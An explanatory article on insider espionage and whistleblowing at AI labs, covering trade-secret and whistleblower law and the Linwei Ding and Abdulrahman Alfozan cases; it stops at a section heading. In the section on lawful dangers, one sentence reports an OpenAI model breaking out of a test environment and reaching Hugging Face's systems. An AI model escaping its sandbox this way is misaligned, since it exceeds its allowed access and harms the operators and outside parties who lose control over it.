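# Insider espionage and whistleblowing in AI labs

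## What AI labs keep secret, and how staff disclose it

Insider espionage and whistleblowing are two ways confidential information leaves an AI company. Both begin with an insider, someone with authorised access to the company's premises, systems or information, such as an employee or contractor. A spy passes the information to a foreign state or competitor, while a whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure, whatever its motive or recipient, so all espionage and some whistleblowing count as leaks.

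Insider espionage and whistleblowing matter most at the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies own technology that rivals and governments want, and they have information about the dangers of their models that hardly anyone outside has. The same employee often has access to both, sometimes in the same file. Security staff use the term "insider threat" for the risk that an insider will use this access to harm the organisation or others, deliberately or carelessly. A company that responds to this threat with blanket secrecy also makes it harder for its staff to report a danger.

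### What a lab guards

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, describes weights as the product of everything expensive in training, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the company's monitoring or usage limits. The size of the weights gives the defender some help, since those of a frontier model fill terabytes and a company can watch for a transfer that large. It also helps that most people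 who work with a model don't need to read the whole file.

Training methods are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, examine the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. So a good method can partly make up for chips that a rival cannot buy. Their illustration is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American systems on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power. (The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run left out its earlier research and experiments, so the popular version of this story flatters the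 method somewhat.)

Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately, whereas a stolen method helps them build several later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine someone who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, before its inventors published it. That person would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Only a recipient with enough computing power, data and engineers could use a method this way, and anyone else would have to sell it on.

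People can also take a method out of a lab in their heads. Participants in a workshop that the RAND team held in 2025 thought that even the attention mechanism, on which most current language models rest, could have escaped through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. This is the judgement of about twenty specialists, not a count of actual thefts, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Other methods are too long to remember, such as a complete training pipeline, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code. A single method may also exist in code, in internal documentation and in the knowledge of the people who wrote it, so securing the code alone does not keep it secret.

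A competitor that obtains source code can skip the engineering as well as the discovery. Designs for chips and data centres help a company get more computing for the same money, and the criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, centred on such files. A competitor can learn from product plans what is coming and which suppliers can make it. In a 2026 lawsuit, summarised by the legal news service Mondaq, Apple accuses OpenAI of taking its hardware secrets, partly by having job candidates bring prototypes and design files to interviews. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

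Labs also keep safety findings secret, including results of tests for dangerous abilities, known holes in safeguards, and records of incidents. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that the companies hold a good deal of such information and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. A regulator could use this information to judge whether a model is fit for release, but an attacker could use it to get round the safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warns in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that publishing details of a dangerous capability might help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it.

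### The law on taking secrets

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The definition covers intangible information, so a method can qualify without being written down. It is lawful to work out a method independently or to reverse-engineer it from a product.

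Which secrecy measures count as reasonable depends on the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) lists measures that courts have accepted, including limits on access, confidentiality agreements and clear notice to staff that the information is secret. A company does not have to withhold secrets from employees who need them for their work.

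The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. One is theft of trade secrets, under 18 U.S.C. § 1832. Prosecutors must show that a person knowingly took, copied, sent or received a trade secret, intending to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intending or knowing that the owner would be harmed. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone profited or that the owner was harmed, because both elements concern the thief's state of mind. But the Congressional Research Service points out that a person who intended no economic benefit for anyone has not broken section 1832. An archived manual page from the U.S. Department of Justice, *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, gives prosecutors the same reading.

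Economic espionage, under section 1831, is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". An instrumentality is any body, including a company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The benefit need not be economic, and the maximum penalty rises to fifteen years in prison and a fine of $5 million. Under the model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the government must prove the defendant's intent or knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. An engineer who takes secrets to a private start-up abroad therefore commits economic espionage only if he intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an agent or instrumentality of one.

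The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a civil claim that lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court for damages and an injunction, an order that forbids someone to use or pass on the secret. If the taking was wilful and malicious, the court may add up to twice the amount of the damages. The civil claim is wider than the crime in section 1832 because disclosure in breach of a duty of secrecy is enough, and the owner need not prove that anybody was meant to gain. An employee who gives a trade secret to a newspaper out of conscience may be safe from section 1832 and still lose a lawsuit.

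Under the act's civil provisions, a court may not use an injunction to stop a person from taking a new job, and any conditions it sets on that job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not simply on what the person knows. Section 1833(b) also gives people, including contractors, immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity does not excuse unauthorized access to files, and because it covers only trade-secret law, the employer can still respond in other ways.

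### Contracts, dismissal and retaliation

Most AI companies use contracts as well as trade-secret law to protect themselves. In a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, an employee promises not to reveal certain information, whether or not it would qualify as a trade secret. In a non-disparagement agreement, an employee promises not to criticise the company. Congress defined both terms for the *Speak Out Act* (2022), a law on sexual harassment and assault disputes. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that law describes a non-disparagement clause as one that forbids a "negative statement" about another party that relates to the contract or dispute. Because such a clause can cover criticism whatever its source, a former employee who criticises a company using only newspaper reports may break a non-disparagement agreement without breaking a confidentiality agreement.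 LawAI reads the exit papers that OpenAI used until 2024 as a lifelong ban on criticism, even criticism based on publicly known facts. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions.

American courts generally enforce the contracts adults sign. They sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower because enforcement would violate public policy, but an employee cannot count on that beforehand. Some employees may therefore stay silent for fear of a lawsuit they would have won.

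The employment relationship gives the company more leverage. Most American employees work "at will", which means the employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or without stating a reason, and they may leave on the same terms. A disclosure is "protected" if a law forbids retaliation for it, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment. An employee punished for a protected disclosure can usually sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get the job back. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, though LawAI notes that it is hard to predict whether this will cover a given case, even with a lawyer's help. Because an at-will employer does not have to give a reason, much of the argument in such a case is about what the real reason was.

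### Who receives it, and why

Disclosures differ in what is disclosed, who receives it and why. The table shows how American law broadly treats combinations of content and recipient, and lists the likely motives.

| Recipient | A capability secret (weights, a method, a chip design) | Evidence of danger (a failed test, a hidden incident) | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Ordinary work, if the manager has access to it | An internal report, usually the first step | Conscience; career |
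| Board | Unusual, but still inside the company | An internal report over the managers' heads | Conscience |
| Regulator | Immune from trade-secret claims if confidential and solely to report a suspected breach of law | Whistleblowing in the ordinary sense; protection from dismissal depends on the statute | Conscience; money, where an agency pays rewards |
| Press | A leak, open to a civil suit; criminal under section 1832 only if someone is meant to profit | A leak that may also be whistleblowing, with little protection | Conscience; sometimes career |
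| Rival lab | Typically trade-secret theft | A warning with no official channel; theft if it carries secrets and someone is meant to profit | Money; career; conceivably conscience |
| Foreign state | Economic espionage | Also economic espionage, if it contains a trade secret and the insider knows the state will benefit | Allegiance; money; conceivably conscience |

Motive does not reliably distinguish whistleblowing from espionage. A person can report fraud for money and do nothing wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Conscience is no defence under section 1831, because an engineer who gives a trade secret to a second country in the sincere belief that the world is safer with two AI powers still knows that the country's government will benefit.

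The recipient matters more in distinguishing whistleblowing from espionage, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose a lab tests a new model and finds that, with a little coaxing, it can guide an ordinary user through sabotaging a water-treatment plant. The forty-page test report explains the training method behind the new ability and contradicts the company's public claim that the model had passed.

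In one case, an engineer sends the report to a competitor that has offered her a job, so that the competitor can copy the method. She has knowingly taken a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, harming her employer, which is theft under section 1832. In the other case, a colleague who has the report for his daily work suspects that the public statement broke the law. He gives the same forty pages to a lawyer, who passes them in confidence to a state official. If reporting the suspected violation is his only purpose, section 1833(b) protects him from any trade-secret claim.

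### Dangerous but not illegal

If the company instead tests the model, sees the result and releases the model without any public statement, the release may be reckless, but possibly no law forbids it. In that case the colleague has no violation to suspect, so he loses his immunity for disclosing the trade secrets in his report. He may also lose his protection from dismissal, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts. California's general statute, which covers much of the industry's workforce, protects employees who report a breach of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a lawful danger.

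*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter, objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold consider a company that finds its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and misstates the test results in public. They find it doubtful that even this conduct is unlawful. After a disaster, a prosecutor might make one of the broad federal criminal laws fit, but that is little help to an employee deciding whether to speak up beforehand. Bullock and Arnold compare the situation to that of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. The courts took until 2005 to settle the legal position of Napster and its successors.

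In 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. An employee who reported the breach afterwards could at least point to an event, but one who gave a warning beforehand, when it would have been most useful, could point only to a risk.

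Some laws protect people who report a danger even when nobody has broken a rule. LawAI lists several in a separate commentary. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", railway workers may report hazardous conditions, and Illinois applies a test much like the federal one to employees in general. California has had a law specific to frontier AI since the beginning of 2026, but Sayidali and colleagues note that it protects safety disclosures only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Their preferred remedy is a bill, before Congress in August 2026, that would apply the "substantial and specific" test to AI companies.

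LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could acquire a competitor's weights and methods by hiring one employee with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, and dangerous techniques might spread. A law can avoid most of these problems by limiting who may receive a protected disclosure. As Bullock and Arnold describe it, the bill before Congress protects reports of danger made to appropriate officials or within the company, but not to the press or watchdog groups. If officials ignore a report, the employee has nowhere else to take it with legal protection. The bill also probably wouldn't cover concerns about speculative future harms, which make up many of the concerns about AI.

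Regulating AI itself also narrows the gap. California's general statute covers breaches of any law, so each new duty on developers adds to what their staff can safely report. *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry*, a commentary published by Bloomberg Tax, argues that a system that protects whistleblowers but gives up on regulating the technology leaves individual employees as the only check on it. Even a well-protected employee can do little more than warn an official, who may have no power to stop a release that no rule forbids.

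## Linwei Ding and Google: theft proved, espionage not

While working at Google, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres and set up a start-up in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In the Justice Department's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of espionage and let the theft convictions stand. Both sides are appealing. Much of *United States v. Ding* concerns whether an engineer who steals secrets to build a company in China also intends to benefit the Chinese government, and at what point the law requires him to have that intent.

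### Two start-ups and a talent plan

Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Google hired him in 2019 to help develop software for the supercomputing data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware as well as the software.

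Prosecutors said Ding began moving this information to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until spring 2023. A Google security manager testified that he had copied the material in a way that got past the company's security systems, according to trial reports on *USA v. Ding* by the legal news service Law360.

In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese technology company, sent Ding several emails indicating that Ding was becoming its chief technology officer. According to the prosecution's account in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Ding was in China from the end of October 2022 until late March 2023 and took part in meetings with investors to raise money for Rongshu. By early 2023, prosecutors said, he was also founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive.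 Zhisuan offered a software platform for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company.

Most of the evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state dates from the autumn of 2023. In November he pitched Zhisuan in Beijing at the Demo Day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that runs a start-up training camp twice a year (The Wire China, *The Moonlighter*, 2026). That month he also circulated a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Late in the year he applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of China's schemes for attracting technologists with funding. In his application, he promised to help China reach computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Justice Department also said that he meant to help two entities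 controlled by the Chinese government by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

Ding tried to hide all this from Google. While he was in China, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices so that he would appear to be at work. An FBI agent told the jury that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president whom he had named as a business reference. Prosecutors said that he also lied to an investigator about whether he had Google documents on his own computer. These deceptions are good evidence that he knew Google would object, but they do little to show that he was stealing to help China, because he would have needed the same tricks if he had been stealing only for himself.

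Google found out about the Beijing presentation in late 2023 and locked Ding out of its network. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his personal laptop. The download later became important to the espionage charges.

In March 2024 prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). That indictment did not mention espionage. A second indictment, in February 2025, sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged him with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each category.

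### How much he took

Press reports give at least five different figures for the size of the theft, but the figures are mostly consistent because they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Prosecutors, in press reports | Confidential files that Ding uploaded, probably in an earlier count |
| More than 1,000 files | Indictment of February 2025 | The same uploads, in a larger count of unique files |
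| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Prosecutors' total | Everything he transferred in 2022 and 2023 |
| More than 2,000 pages | Justice Department, after the verdict | Confidential pages containing AI trade secrets |
| 105 documents | Trial | Documents that prosecutors asked the jury to treat as trade secrets |

NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, traces the count of more than 1,000 files to the second indictment, and the total of 1,255 fits that count. Courthouse News and Mint attribute the lower figure of 500 to prosecutors. The 2,000 pages are probably the length of the 105 documents. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because these documents would then average about nineteen pages, compared with eleven for the whole collection. The 105 documents matter most for the verdict because Ding could be guilty of stealing trade secrets only if some of what he took was a trade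 secret, and prosecutors claimed this for about one document in twelve.

The 105 documents covered Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it designs for AI work, and its systems built on graphics processing units, the more common kind of AI chip. They also covered a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google had developed some of these chip designs to gain an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to depend less on the chip maker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). None of the seven categories included model weights, so a recipient could not have used these files to run a Google model. Building anything from them would have required money and factories.

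The prosecution and defence disagreed at trial about how much the files would have helped. The prosecution's experts testified that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. A technical expert for the defence told the jury that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the files and that they had minimal value to competitors.

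### The trial

The trial opened on 12 January 2026. Prosecutors said Ding was driven by greed and wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, answered that Google and the government had decided to target him and were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Chhabria had earlier suppressed evidence from Ding's FBI interview, and he warned the defence lawyers that by suggesting collusion they were in "grave danger" of making him admit that evidence.

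The main defence was that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports the defence's argument that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents. Grant Fondo, Ding's lead lawyer, said that nobody at Google seemed to know how its confidentiality labels worked.

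This was a reasonable defence to try, since 160,000 people probably did not need to read about the design of AI chips. But the law does not require perfect secrecy, and everyone with access was inside the company or working for it. The argument about patents is stronger, since published information cannot be secret, but it applied to only some of the material.

Fondo also argued that the government had no evidence of what Ding meant to do with the documents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," he said. Prosecutors replied with a timeline in which Ding uploaded more files when investors in China wanted more technical detail. Even if Ding never used the documents, that is a weak defence to a charge of trade-secret theft, since prosecutors need not show that anyone profited.

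On 29 January the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The verdict was unanimous and took three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets, so they had less than two minutes on average for each one.

Ding's lawyers then asked Chhabria to undo the verdict, partly on the ground that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Lawyers in American trials may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their ethnicity. Chhabria rejected the claim in June (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). Two weeks later he upheld the theft convictions but put off the question of espionage. He wrote in the order of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended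 to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*).

### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

Before the trial, Chhabria had ruled mostly in the prosecution's favour on the meaning of the espionage statute, section 1831. He rejected Ding's argument that the section applies only if a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, because the text contains no such requirement and the word "espionage" in the title does not add one. He also held that Ding could be guilty even if, as Ding argued, he never disclosed the secrets to anyone, because intent or knowledge is enough. He read "benefit" broadly, to include a strategic, tactical or reputational gain, because section 1831 lacks the word "economically", which appears in section 1832.

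The judge let the charges go to trial chiefly because of an internal Zhisuan memo, which stated that the company was marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments. He was less persuaded by the claim that Ding had wanted to advance China's national AI goals. He found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state, since Ding may simply have been taking an opportunity the state offered. Prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests". The talent-plan application is ambiguous on this point. Its promise to help China with computing infrastructure could refer to the government or to the country's industry, or Ding may have written it only to get the money.

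After the trial, the main problem with the espionage charges was timing. A theft is economic espionage only if the thief has the required intent or knowledge when he commits it. If an engineer copies a design to start his own business and months later decides to offer it to a foreign ministry, the later decision does not change his intent when he copied it. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023. The evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023, at least five months after the last upload presented to the jury as a theft.

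Prosecutor Casey Boome first argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to partner with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, because he later did so. At a hearing in May 2026, Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could think so. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

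The prosecution had already told the jury that Ding made the uploads because he wanted to build his own company, a good explanation that doesn't involve a government. Boome's reasoning still has some basis, because courts often infer an earlier plan from later conduct, and someone who wants to build a supercomputer in China may well expect public bodies to be among his customers.

The December 2023 download offered another way to prove espionage. By then Ding had applied to the talent plan and pitched in Beijing, so if the download was itself a theft, the act and the intent would coincide. Chhabria did not accept that the download was a theft. In his view, each upload could count as a separate theft because it took new information from Google, but the download only moved already stolen documents "to a different medium". The prosecutors' inconsistent descriptions of the download did not help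 their case. In May they called the uploads and the download two separate instances of the same crime. At a June hearing, reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, they called them different means of committing one crime, in a continuing course of conduct.

Chhabria also objected that the prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a theft. Fondo said that they "could have cured it with a few sentences" at the trial. Prosecutors could argue on appeal that the download counts as a theft, since section 1831 lists downloading as well as uploading among the acts it forbids. That argument would not answer the objection about what the jury heard.

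On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. A judge may overturn a guilty verdict in this way only if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes Chhabria's order. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence "merely suggested" that by the last months of 2023 Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

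That last remark is unclear, but the safer reading is that Ding formed the intent to sell to a government too late, and that even then it was weak. Chhabria probably did not mean that a person with such an intent can never commit economic espionage. A government that buys a useful service benefits from it, and before the trial he had accepted that selling services to state bodies could support the charge.

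The order also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). Two lawyers suggest in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof of intent. This makes sense here, because the prosecution needed the jury to believe that Ding had formed a plan in 2022 and carried it out over a year and a half, and signs of improvisation made that harder to believe.

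Prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding was working for China, since the statute also covers an engineer who acts on his own with the required intent or knowledge. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* went further than the ruling when it explained the acquittal by saying that they had never proved it.

### The sentence and the appeals

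Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026), and the defence called the case for that sentence speculative. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They said that he was the primary caregiver of his eight-year-old son, would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and might have to leave the United States. They added that Zhisuan was defunct.

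The federal sentencing guidelines, which are not binding, gave a range of zero to six months. On 1 September Chhabria exceeded that range, sentencing Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He said the range did not reflect the seriousness of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". That description seems at odds with his order twelve days earlier, in which he called the theft "feeble". Perhaps he thought Ding had copied the documents systematically but was inept at using them.

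Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution for part of Google's losses. Reports differ on the fine. Mint and NDTV Profit say it was $25,000, but both rely on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, so they count as one source. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) says it was $2,500.

By October 2026 both sides were appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), while MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction for theft. Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, but here a jury had already convicted, and a higher court could restore its verdict without a second trial. The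 Next Web calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, but it may be easier to meet than that suggests, because the appeal judges will review the evidence afresh and must read it as favourably to the verdict as possible. If the government wins, Ding will face a new sentencing, with up to fifteen years on each espionage count.

### A weak law or an overcharged case

One could conclude that American law is too weak on thefts of AI technology. Ding took design documents for one of the world's leading AI supercomputers, offered in Beijing to replicate it, applied for state money, and was sentenced to less than a year. The rule on timing also favours a thief who copies first and looks for a buyer later, even though a foreign government that obtains the design gains just as much either way. This is the best argument for changing the statute, perhaps by making it a separate offence to offer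 stolen secrets to a foreign government.

But the acquittal does not explain why the sentence was so short. The seven theft counts, under section 1832, still carried up to ten years each. The Justice Department reports that in another trade-secret case, a judge in Los Angeles sentenced the engineer Chenguang Gong to 46 months on a single count of theft. The comparison is loose, because Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and the technologies he stole included systems for detecting missile launches. The sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, and a range of zero to six months implies that the court found little of it. A likely reason for the short sentence is how courts value a stolen design that nobody has yet used.

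Alternatively, the government may have overcharged. It first charged Ding with four counts of theft and added espionage charges eleven months later. Before the trial, Chhabria told prosecutors which part of their theory he doubted. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", and FDD's policy brief *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) used almost the same words. The phrase suggests that Ding was acting for the state, but Chhabria found no evidence of that.

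The espionage charges had some basis. Judge Chhabria let them go to trial, twelve jurors accepted them, and Ding had approached Chinese state bodies in late 2023. But the prosecutors tied the charges to uploads that came before their best evidence. On what is known so far, overcharging explains the result better than a weak statute does, because Chhabria read the statute about as broadly as the prosecutors could have hoped. The appeal could still change this.

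Proving economic espionage can be difficult even where the link to a state is obvious. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a fifteen-year-old prosecution in the same federal district against Pangang Group and three of its subsidiaries. Pangang is a Chinese state-owned enterprise, so nobody had to infer its connection to the government from a grant application. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the department dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the charges again.

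The government can also act without a jury, by imposing sanctions for trade secret theft under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The Trump administration first used the act in February 2026. The law firm Foley points out in *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or those who profit are abroad. On 19 October the State Department used the act against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, a period that includes only the last few months of Ding's uploads.

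If Zhisuan is defunct, as Ding's lawyers say, the sanctions matter mainly to MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry has declared its "firm opposition" to the sanctions.

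## The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

Seven weeks after Judge Chhabria acquitted Linwei Ding of espionage, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, in the same federal district. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. He has pleaded not guilty. Senior officials called the arrest a matter of national security, but the only charge is one count of intercepting oral communications. Nobody has publicly shown that Saudi Arabia asked for a recording or received one.

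### The recorder and the recordings

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley, spent five years at Meta and become a US permanent resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*.

OpenAI's security team found the recorder on 30 September 2026, in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and for briefing government officials. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to be there, and that the device had been in place since about 28 September. The room had no camera, so no footage shows who installed the recorder, though other cameras recorded Alfozan nearby. The company then put a camera in the room, which prosecutors say filmed him on 5 October checking the place where the recorder had been. Later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended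 elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

Prosecutors also say Alfozan searched a workplace tool to find out where executives met and when outside partners were visiting. They link him to questions about covert recording asked on a chatbot account associated with his wife, which shared several identifiers with his own. The chatbot evidence depends on showing that he typed the questions. The footage of 5 October is harder to explain innocently, if it shows what prosecutors say it does.

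The FBI arrested him on 9 October by most accounts, although The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives the date as 8 October. OpenAI fired him the same day.

Prosecutors made the most serious allegations six weeks later, in a filing of 23 November. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September. He allegedly sorted them by date, renamed them by subject, transcribed them with AI and uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held photographs of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership". These details come from Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, whose headline states as fact what Alfozan denies.

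The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings. Its article *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* attributes all of them to the device in the conference room. That is impossible if the device was there only from 28 to 30 September, a span of 48 hours. OpenAI's investigators also recovered no files from its memory card. Most of the recordings must have come from other equipment or from an earlier placement, and the press reports do not specify which.

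### One count of eavesdropping

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October. The indictment's single count covers about 28 September to 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. Most of the September recordings therefore probably fall outside that period. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, with a fine of up to $250,000 and three years of supervised release. If a jury convicts him, he will also have to surrender the recording equipment.

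In their original complaint, prosecutors described the offence as including an attempt to use a device to intercept speech. They do not have to show that the conversations were valuable, or who was to receive them and why. They have not charged Alfozan with trade-secret theft, economic espionage or acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. The first two charges would require proof of who was to benefit, and the espionage case against Ding failed on that point. Prosecutors said in October that the investigation might lead to "additional serious charges".

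OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the assets a thief could use immediately, but not about what someone recording executives' meetings would be after, such as product plans, deal terms, and research methods simple enough to explain aloud. OpenAI also made the statement before prosecutors publicly described the recordings, so it does not contradict their later claim that many of them "involve discussions of what may be trade secrets".

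### Two accounts of his Saudi ties

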